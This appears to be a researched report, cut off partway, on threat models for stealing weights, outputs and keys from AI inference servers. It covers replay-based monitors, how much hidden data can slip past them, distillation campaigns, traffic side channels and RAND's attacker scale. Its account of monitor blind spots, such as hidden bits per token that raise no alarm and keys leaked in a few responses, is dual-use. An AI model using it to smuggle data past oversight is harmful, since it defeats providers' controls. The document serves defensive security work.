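# Threat models for the theft of model weights and generated outputs from AI inference servers

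## How an inference server works and what a threat model contains

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, at a cost that rises with each generation of models, and anyone who has them can run the model. An inference server is a machine that holds the weights and uses them to generate responses to users' requests. It is an obvious target for theft because it keeps the weights in memory and is always connected to the outside world. A thief might want the weights, or might settle for the text that the model produces.

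Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of a system. Before security engineers build defences against it, they write a threat model, a statement of what they are protecting and from whom, what that adversary controls, which channels data could leave through, and what they take on trust. Writing a useful threat model for an inference server requires some knowledge of what the server does.

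### One request, there and back

A user types a question into a chat window, or a program sends one through the provider's application programming interface (API). The request first reaches an API gateway, a machine at the edge of the provider's network that checks the account and forwards the request to an inference server. The gateway is also a natural place to keep records. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the gateway is the inference server's only link to the outside and logs every input and output, along with the model release, code version and seed (the number that fixes the server's random choices).

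Software on the inference server splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. The GPUs, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic, then work in two phases, called prefill and decode. During prefill, they process the whole prompt in one parallel pass. During decode, they produce the response one token at a time, adding each token to the text that the model processes to produce the next. Decode is slow because every step has to load the stored intermediate results for all the text so far. Rinberg and colleagues put prefill's throughput at 3 to 10 times that of decode. This difference helps defenders because a trusted machine can check an entire finished response in a single prefill pass, and inference verification depends on this.

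An inference server groups waiting requests into a batch and runs them together, because handling them one by one would leave most of its GPU capacity idle. The batch size changes from moment to moment with the load. The server then converts the finished tokens to text and returns it to the user through the gateway.

### Tokens, probabilities and seeds

At each step the model produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The server turns the logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

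$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, a high one spreads it out, and at zero the server always picks the top token. Many servers also discard unlikely candidates at this point, for instance everything outside the top 50.

Then the server draws a token at random from the remaining candidates. It uses a generator that takes the seed and the position in the text and returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. For example, three candidates with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 cover the ranges 0 to 0.50, 0.50 to 0.80 and 0.80 to 1. If the generator returns 0.62, the server picks the second candidate. Ollama and Hugging Face's software sample this way. vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine, instead uses the Gumbel-Max trick, which adds seeded noise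 to each candidate's score and picks the candidate with the highest total. With either method, the same probabilities and seed always produce the same token at a given position.

A second machine with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should therefore reproduce the response token for token. It nearly does.

### Why the same seed can give a different response

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup>. The computer returns 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but it returns 0.1 if 10<sup>20</sup> is subtracted from itself first. Summing the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders gave 102 different results.

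On a real server, the order of additions changes mainly because batch size varies. GPU routines split up a long sum differently depending on how many requests they process together, so a request in a small batch gets its additions in a different order from the same request in a large one. Users can't control the load, so the variation looks random to them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), on another widely used serving engine, also names varying batch size as the largest source. The usual explanation is that parallel threads may finish in any order, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) still lists thread scheduling among the causes. But when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. The differences caused by reordering start small, but *LLM-42* (2026) describes how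 they propagate through the model's layers and from one decoding step to the next.

Changing the GPU type, the software version or the number of GPUs that share the work has similar effects. So does changing the arithmetic format, as the rounding examples in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) show. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, the choice of sub-networks can also depend on what else is in the batch.

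Most of this noise has no visible effect, but it can change which token is picked when two candidates are almost tied or when the random draw falls almost exactly on a boundary. In the example above, the boundary between the first and second tokens is at 0.50. If the generator returns 0.50001 and rounding on another machine has moved the boundary to 0.50002, that machine picks the first token where the original picked the second. The rest of the two texts can then differ too, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

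Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

Counting matching tokens one position at a time, with the earlier text kept the same, is more useful to a defender. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) fed finished responses to a trusted replay on one type of GPU (Nvidia's H200) and recorded how often the replay picked the same token as the original run.

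| How the original run differed from the replay | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No difference | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Work split over four H200s | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Older GPU (A100) | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Other serving software (Hugging Face) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Wrong seed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The disagreements in the first four rows are benign mismatches, meaning tokens that differ from the replay's prediction only because of numerical differences. Changing the hardware or software barely affects agreement for the two smaller models. It affects Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, a good deal more, and Karvonen and colleagues' summary figure of over 98% agreement does not hold for all of that model's rows. In the last row, three quarters or more of the tokens still match even though the seed is completely wrong, because at most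 positions one token has nearly all the probability and the random draw makes no difference. A high match rate is thus weak evidence that a response is honest, since only the minority of positions where more than one token had a real chance of being chosen are informative.

Hosted services appear noisier than a laboratory machine. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with one seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and arranged the responses as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had a single continuation and about 5% had two. With Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, 99.8% had a single continuation. This was one prompt, so the exact rates may not hold for others, but the batch-size explanation predicts this contrast.

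A provider can remove much of the noise. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling, while reproducible arithmetic requires GPU routines whose results do not depend on the batch. With such routines, all 1,000 of the Feynman responses were identical. In a separate speed test, a run with these routines took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the type of GPU stay the same, and large deployments often mix GPU types. A security team should expect some benign mismatches unless it knows that its provider has accepted slower inference to eliminate them.

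### Why this server is hard to protect

A provider can encrypt a backup of the weights and keep the key somewhere else, but it cannot keep the weights encrypted while they are in use, because the GPUs need the actual numbers to multiply by them. For most systems that hold secrets, a strict egress limit (a cap on the rate at which data leaves) is a strong defence. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method. But a provider cannot disconnect an inference server or set its cap lower than the traffic that paying users need.

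Rinberg and colleagues credit the defender with two advantages. The weights are large, and the server's work is predictable, consisting of matrix multiplications that turn text into text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so a thief has to keep copying and stay hidden for longer than one who can profit from a small set of customer records. The paper adds that inspectors have a clear idea of what normal traffic looks like because the server does one job in one format, but that its load varies so much that extra activity could pass for an ordinary busy spell. An attacker can also reduce the size advantage by compressing the weights first.

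The attacker's main advantage is the volume of legitimate traffic, because users make an enormous number of calls every day and each one sends data out.

A fictional provider has a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte (TB), which is 10<sup>12</sup> bytes or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and it sends its users the same amount of text each day. At 4 bytes a token and 500 tokens a response, that is 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens and 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> responses a day, or nearly 5,800 responses a second. The daily volume and the 2-kilobyte response match the figures that Rinberg and colleagues use to work out how much traffic to check. The model is fairly small. Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each for a model like GPT-4, which comes to 3.6 TB.

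Rinberg and colleagues describe a 1 TB model and "1000Gb" of daily traffic. Gb normally means gigabits, but 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, and sending out 1 TB at that daily rate would take eight days. They estimate about one day, so they must mean gigabytes. All sizes for the fictional provider are in bytes unless marked as bits.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model for this server has six parts: the asset, the adversary, the adversary's access, the channel, the trust assumptions and the defence goal. Two research groups have published fairly complete threat models, which differ in nearly every part.

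| Part | Brown and colleagues | Rinberg and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset: what is worth stealing | The weights themselves; an imitation trained on the model's outputs does not count | The weights, which the mathematics represents as random bits |
| Adversary: who wants it | A skilled intruder who stays hidden for a long time | An intruder with a partner outside |
| Access: what they hold | The unencrypted weights and many fake user accounts, but no physical presence | Every outgoing message, and the content of the partner's requests |
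| Channel: how data leaves | Ordinary-looking text, images, audio or video | Ordinary-looking text; no leaks through timing or other side effects |
| Trust: what must hold | Inspection forces all traffic into the expected formats | An honest replay machine, tamper-evident logs, and a secret random choice of responses to check |
| Goal: what counts as success | Detection before the full copy has left | A ceiling on the hidden data that can leave without a flag, at a chosen rate of false alarms |

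Small changes to such a table can greatly change the answer. Brown and colleagues estimate that letting each user generate one image a day on top of ten pages of text multiplies the outgoing data by about fifty. If a team wrote "text" in the channel row and later enabled image generation, its calculation would no longer describe its service.

The trust row needs the most scrutiny, since a guarantee fails as soon as one of its assumptions does. If the intruder can find out which responses the replay machine will check, they can use the others without being detected by it. Assumptions can also contradict each other. In their main text, Rinberg and colleagues assume as a worst case that the outside partner controls the random seeds, but their appendix on trust requires that the adversary cannot choose or influence the seed. Each assumption is reasonable, but one deployment cannot satisfy both,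 so a team that borrows the method has to decide which describes its own API.

### Why a monitor needs a threat model first

Suppose a team builds a monitor without a threat model, and it raises an alarm whenever a token differs from the trusted replay. With a benign mismatch rate of 2%, the fictional provider would get 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> alarms a day with no attacker present. The team therefore has to combine the monitor's scores over a larger unit, such as a response, a user, a GPU or a week. Rinberg and colleagues argue that no choice is right in general, because the defender does not know in advance how an adversary will distribute the attempt. Choosing between the mean score and the 90th percentile also involves a guess about the attacker. A monitor that averages over each user is suited to catching an intruder who works through a single account, but could miss one who alters a single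 token in each of many accounts. A reported detection rate of 99% has no clear meaning unless the team specifies which of these attackers the monitor is meant to catch.

How much data can safely get out also depends on the threat model. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their method would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days. That delay may well be enough for a provider that expects its model to be out of date within six months. It doesn't help if the intruder's partner already has an encrypted backup of the weights and needs only the key, which is a few dozen bytes long and would fit in one response.

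## What can be stolen: weights, generated outputs and small secrets

An inference server holds or handles three kinds of asset: the weights, the generated outputs (along with users' prompts), and small secrets such as passwords and encryption keys. The distinction matters because a 200-day delay protects a terabyte of weights but not a 32-byte key. Outputs have two rows in the comparison below because collecting a model's responses to train a rival model is a very different kind of theft from reading a user's conversation.

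| Asset | Typical size | What a part is worth | Does the thief have to break in? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 1 TB for the fictional provider | Little if the part is arbitrary, possibly a lot if the thief chose it well | Yes |
| Outputs collected for training | About 300 GB for one large campaign in 2026 | A good deal, since each exchange is a usable training example | No, accounts are enough |
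| Other people's prompts and responses | A few kilobytes per conversation | One conversation can do the damage | Not always: resellers and network observers can do without |
| Small secrets | 32 bytes for a 256-bit key | Almost nothing until the thief has all of it | Usually |

### Half a model

Slowing down a weight theft only makes sense if part of a model is worth far less than the whole, as Brown and colleagues assume. If half the weights were worth half as much as the full set, the intruder would profit from the first day, and a monitor that caught them after they had copied 60% of the weights would be too late.

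Suppose the security team cuts off an intruder who has copied 500 GB of the fictional provider's 1 TB model. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the numbers produced by the layer before it. If the intruder copied the layers in order, starting with the first, they have the half of the stack that turns a prompt into intermediate numbers, but not the half needed to choose a token. If they copied scattered fragments of every layer, they are no better off, because each layer produces wrong results and the next one builds on them. Brown and colleagues are right in both cases.

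But an intruder who expects to be interrupted can plan to take only part of the data. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed layers from open-weight models and lightly retrained the rest. Scores on question-answering tests barely fell until a large share of the layers had been removed, up to half in some cases. Difficult reasoning would probably suffer more, but the result was still a working model. Developers also often store each weight in 16 bits and run the same model at 8 bits with little loss of quality, so half the bytes could hold a slightly less precise copy of the entire model. The thief could also try to train replacements for missing layers on the model's own responses, which anyone with an account can collect.

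So the premise holds for a copy that stops at an arbitrary point, but not for one the thief designed to be useful before it is complete. A team should base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be well under half the size of the file on disk.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a security problem when a competitor collects outputs in bulk against the provider's terms of use. The competitor does not need to compromise the inference server, only to open accounts, send prompts and save the responses.

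On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI released a joint advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' development strategy.

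According to the agencies, the firms spread their requests across the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, and aggregators that obscure who the user is. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They also use grey-market proxies, known as transfer stations, to get around regional restrictions. When a provider blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. They check the quality of the responses to detect whether a provider has started tampering with them.

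In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs. In June Anthropic complained to the Senate about Alibaba, according to Caixin Global (2026). By September Anthropic was accusing seven labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

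The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives Anthropic's September figures for Alibaba: over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At the peak, each account averaged around 850 exchanges a day, more than the February accounts averaged in total. At the fictional provider's 2 kilobytes per response, the 151 million exchanges come to about 300 GB of text, and the peak day would be only 0.6% of the provider's traffic. Any egress limit loose enough for paying customers would also allow this extraction. Anthropic's count also suggests that the agencies' "millions of exchanges", for six firms over nearly two years, is a very loose minimum.

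Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reported that the accused firms DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's AI development to its own technological strength, and the Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Commerce Ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. In July, when the US first accused Moonshot over Kimi K3, the ministry had likewise flatly denied any distillation of US models while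 arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to a note accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

The second argument has support in Silicon Valley. Caixin Global reports that in July Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate development methods with unauthorised data collection. That is a fair point about the technique, but it does not answer the allegation about tens of thousands of fake accounts.

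The evidence is uneven. In July, before the advisory, researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence for the Kimi K3 claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The advisory added long lists of models, but some of the details can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

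The US providers have an obvious interest in the outcome, but they can see their own account records, and two of them have described similar behaviour. Bulk collection of outputs in breach of the terms of use therefore looks well established, which is enough for a threat model. It is still unclear how much this collection contributed to any Chinese model's ability, and the agencies' claim that it is the core of these firms' work goes beyond the public evidence.

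A distilled model imitates the original and may be worse in ways that standard tests miss, but it can still do commercial damage. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, warned in April that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A partial collection of outputs is also useful, unlike a partial copy of the weights. If a provider stops a campaign after 8 million exchanges instead of 16 million, the collector still has 8 million training examples.

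One of the more valuable outputs is the reasoning trace, the intermediate working that many models write before the final answer. Providers often hide it, partly because it makes good training data, and the agencies list the extraction of reasoning among the campaigns' more advanced tactics. In October 2026, researchers at Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper, according to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026). A team that writes "responses" in its asset row should therefore add the text that the server generates but doesn't show.

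Blocking a collector may only send it to other providers' models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report from November that Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If that is right, the blocks protected OpenAI and Anthropic but did much less for the industry as a whole.

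### Other people's conversations

Transfer stations threaten users as well as providers. These resellers sell access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price, according to ChinaTalk, even though Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that they can afford these prices because they use stolen credentials, swap in other models, and save customers' prompts and outputs to resell as training data. A developer who uses one as a cheap coding assistant may therefore be supplying data for a distillation campaign without knowing it.

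The trade in third-party conversations is harder to catch than a lab running its own accounts. The prompts come from real people asking about their own problems, so they may not show the repetitive patterns of a collection script, and the lab that buys the conversations may never contact the provider. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, while this trade remains elusive.

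An intruder on the inference server can take conversations directly, because the server has to read every prompt to answer it. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) lists private prompts alongside weights among the things a compromised server could hide in ordinary-looking responses to an accomplice. The weights are useful only in bulk, but an intruder might want only a single conversation about a merger, a diagnosis or an unreleased product.

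Thieves can also steal generated outputs from stored logs. The gateway log that Rinberg and colleagues rely on for replay protects the weights, but it also holds a second copy of everyone's conversations, which a thief could take without breaking into the inference server. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database of logs that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log lines, including chat histories and secret keys.

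Someone who only watches the network can still learn about a chatbot's responses. Chatbots usually stream a response in pieces as the model generates it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues found that several assistants were sending one token per packet, so the packet sizes revealed the length of each token. From these lengths alone, the researchers accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

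In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or at Microsoft tried to identify only the topic of a conversation from its encrypted traffic. They recorded the traffic for 100 wordings of a question about the legality of money laundering and for more than 11,000 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart by packet sizes and timings. They tested 28 models from major providers. For many of them, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering) and recall (the share of money-laundering conversations that were flagged).

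A score like that can be misleading when the topic is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 100 false leads for each real one. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also estimated performance at a ratio of 10,000 to 1. For many models, a strict enough setting flagged only conversations on the target topic and still caught 5 to 20% of them. That would be enough for a government that wants a list of names. They also tried three countermeasures (padding packets with random data, sending tokens in groups and adding dummy packets), and each reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it. An observer using this method has to choose a topic in advance and learns nothing about the wording.

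A monitor that replays responses does not help here, because the tokens in a spied-on conversation are all correct. The leak is in how the server delivers them.

### Small secrets

The fictional provider's weights are about 31 billion times as long as a 256-bit key. No defence that works by slowing a leak can slow it that much. If a monitor makes the leak 200 times slower, a key that would have taken one second to send takes a little over three minutes.

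Results from published monitors support this. Rinberg and colleagues' detector limits hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that ceiling, a 2-kilobyte response can still carry up to 80 bits on average, so a key fits into four responses. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a monitor that accumulates evidence across responses, and tested it against an attacker who can work out which token the verifier expects. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it raised no alarm within 250 responses at any rate they tried, up to 0.0304 bits per token. At that highest rate, a key needs about 8,400 tokens. Their figures for honest traffic imply an average of about 280 tokens per response for this model, so the attacker would have the key after about 30 responses. The 1 TB of weights, by contrast, would take nearly three years of the fictional provider's entire output. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues similarly conclude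 that rates this low might slow bulk theft enough, but do not protect small secrets.

Half of a 256-bit key is almost useless to a thief, who would still have 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possibilities to try for the remaining 128 bits. Interrupting a theft would therefore, in principle, work better for keys than for any other asset, but in practice the thief has the whole key before anyone could react.

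The harm from a stolen key depends on what it decrypts. Suppose the fictional provider keeps an encrypted backup of its weights with a storage company, and a thief copies the file. The thief can't read it without the key, so the provider has lost nothing of value yet. The inference server also stores its weights encrypted and decrypts them at startup, and the engineers used the same key for both copies to keep things simple. An intruder on the server who is working with the thief can therefore send out the 32-byte key and give the thief the complete model. The 200-day estimate for sending the terabyte of weights through the monitored channel doesn't apply, because only the key has to leave the server.

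Changing the key after a theft doesn't help, because the old key still decrypts the thief's copy of the weights. The provider has to act beforehand, for example by using a separate key for every copy, so that the key on the server can't decrypt any other. It should also treat a missing encrypted backup as a serious incident, even though nobody can read it yet, because the file will stay valuable for as long as the model does.

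Thefts of small credentials have already led to large losses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks in which criminals used Claude. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another, attackers used a stolen AI API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Neither case involved model weights, but an inference server also holds credentials for the systems around it.

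The random choice of which responses to replay is also a small secret, so, like the backup key, it should never be on the inference server.

### A defence goal for each asset

The goal in protecting the weights is to keep the amount of hidden data that can leak out during the model's useful life below the size of the smallest useful copy. A team can calculate this limit, and a monitor that slows the leak helps the team stay under it.

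The goal for small secrets has to be all-or-nothing. Any key whose loss would be a disaster must be kept where the inference server cannot reach it, because the team should assume that an intruder can send out any key the server can reach.

Users' conversations are more like keys than weights, because each is small enough to steal despite a limit on how much data can leak per day. Such a limit protects most users most of the time, but not the user whose conversation the intruder targets. The provider can reduce what an intruder can take by keeping shorter logs and restricting who can read them, and it can pad its traffic to protect against network observers.

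A provider sells its outputs, so it cannot prevent distillation by keeping them secret, but it can make collecting them on a large scale slow, expensive and less useful. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that providers look for suspicious accounts and usage, such as new accounts that run at maximum from the start or subscriptions with far more use than one person could need. They also advise providers to share information with one another and with cloud platforms, and to subtly alter the responses that suspected distillers receive. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, had already doubted in May that the US government's plans would worry Chinese labs much. Moonshot's reported switch to other suppliers suggests that information-sharing is the measure that deserves the most attention.

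A monitor built to catch weight theft will not detect a distillation campaign. Rinberg and colleagues' method relies on the fact that hiding data in a response forces the server to deviate from what the model would normally produce. They say that it offers no protection if the model reveals its weights as intended behaviour. In a distillation campaign, every response is intended behaviour. The right model produced it with the right seed, so the trusted replay matches it as often as it matches any other customer's response. Making the replay more sensitive wouldn't help, because there is no deviation to find. Distillation differs from ordinary use in who is asking, how much they ask for and for what purpose, and a token-by-token check examines none of these. Account checks may help against both kinds of theft, since a weight thief's partner also has to collect an unusual amount of text.

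The agencies' advice to alter responses can interfere with the protection of the weights. If the provider changes some tokens for a suspected distiller, the replay produces mismatches, just as it would if an intruder had changed them. If the team stopped checking the suspected accounts, an intruder could send anything through them. It is safer to log every alteration and have the verifier apply the same one during the replay.

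## Who the attackers are

Defences that would stop a hobbyist from copying the fictional provider's weights might not slow down a foreign intelligence agency. A security team therefore has to rank attackers before it can say what a defence achieves. The usual scale comes from the US research organisation RAND, whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defines a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each.

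### RAND's scale

| Class | People and skills | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with general security skills | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One person with general security skills | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own attack tools | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or access from inside | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees |
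| OC4 | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | The few operations that a top state cares about most |

Each security level (SL) is the protection a company needs against the attacker class with the same number. A company that claims SL3 for its inference servers is claiming that it could stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee, but not an intelligence agency.

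Each class describes an operation rather than the organisation behind it. An intelligence agency that gives one officer a few weeks, $10,000 and no other help is running an OC2 operation. RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely run OC5 operations. Smaller ones are routine. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a newspaper report that RAND cites. RAND also cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, apparently per year. That would pay for 40 to 80 operations at the OC4 budget limit, but a single operation at the OC5 limit would cost more than a year's spending.

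The budgets cover only the operation itself. A state that already has a stock of unpublished software flaws can use one for far less than it cost to find. So even if a consultant tells the fictional provider that breaking into its servers would cost $5 million, an attacker with a smaller budget may still be able to do it.

RAND ranks attackers on a single scale that combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access, and each class can do whatever the classes below it can. This works well enough for money but less well for access. OC3, for example, includes both an employee who has permission to read the weights but may know nothing about hacking and a team of ten expert hackers who may have no existing access.

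### How RAND estimated what each class can do

An attack vector is a way for an attacker to get closer to the weights. RAND listed 38 of them in nine categories, ranging from password cracking to bribery to a military takeover of the building. Its researchers collected possible vectors from published sources and from interviews with 32 experts: 14 staff of frontier AI companies, 4 independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, 6 government security specialists, 6 people from the security industry and 2 experts on insider threats.

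RAND listed a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several testified that real cases existed but were not public. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 vectors.

The experts then scored the feasibility of each vector for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed against an average tech company with basic, SL1 security. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other vectors to finish the theft. RAND showed the experts its tentative scores, collected their objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. The published scores are rough averages, and RAND ignored any opinion that documented attacks contradicted.

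RAND used these scores to help set the security levels, assigning each vector's countermeasures to the lowest level whose matching class scored above 1. If a vector scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, its countermeasures first appear in SL4, and a company aiming for SL3 can leave them out. Eight of the 38 vectors are like this, probably out of reach for the first three classes but not for states. The difference between a 1 and a 2 therefore matters much more than that between a 4 and a 5, although RAND also adjusted the levels in later rounds with the experts.

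This kind of exercise is good evidence of what well-informed people considered possible in 2024, especially where they agreed. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about what OC1 to OC3 can do. They disagreed widely about physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies and the abilities of OC4 and OC5. They agreed that nobody really knew what was possible with attacks specific to AI systems. The scores are therefore least reliable for state attackers, which are the ones a frontier company most needs help with. Most experts also commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong, so an expert who didn't object to a score may have had no opinion.

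A team also can't read the scores as the chance that someone will steal its weights. An inference server should have much better protection than the average company in RAND's definition, which makes theft harder than the scores suggest. But attackers can keep trying. If ten similar groups try independently and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

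RAND scored each OC3 attack vector for whichever member of the class is best at it, so the scores describe a composite attacker with a gang's hacking skill and an employee's access. A team worried about one angry engineer will find some of these scores too high.

The scores are also becoming outdated. RAND warned that feasibility could change substantially, and AI has since made attackers faster, as in the three-hour cloud takeover that Anthropic described. One person with several weeks can presumably do more now than when RAND asked its experts.

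None of the 38 vectors involves hiding weights in a model's ordinary responses. The scale helps judge who could get onto an inference server, but it doesn't help much in estimating how quickly they could get a terabyte out through monitored traffic.

### Algorithmic insights and the 44 vectors

In July 2026 RAND published a second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same five classes to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to run. It lists 44 attack vectors. Know-how can leak in ways that weights can't, so the increase from 38 doesn't mean that weights became easier to steal in two years. Participants in the report's workshop pointed out that some of the most important ideas in AI are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

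The scores in the two reports measure different things. For the 2026 report, 20 experts gave each vector a yes-or-no rating, and RAND combined the ratings and converted the results to a five-point scale. A high score seems to mean that many experts considered an attack feasible, whereas in the 2024 report it meant that an attack was likely to work. All 20 experts could agree that bribing a researcher is feasible and still expect most attempts to fail.

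The experts rated human intelligence threats, such as recruiting or manipulating employees, as highly feasible for every class from OC1 to OC5. This fits the 2024 interviews, where a consensus was already emerging that insiders were a concern. But the finding doesn't fully apply to weights, because an amateur might persuade a researcher to explain a training technique and still have no way to get a terabyte of weights out of a data centre.

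Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also define five insight security levels, which supplement the weight levels. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The reverse would make little sense, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. Inference servers are relevant to both reports because the software that runs a model quickly and cheaply is an insight. Measures at levels 4 and 5 include isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on staff travel, and companies may need government help with some of them.

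### What counts as an insider

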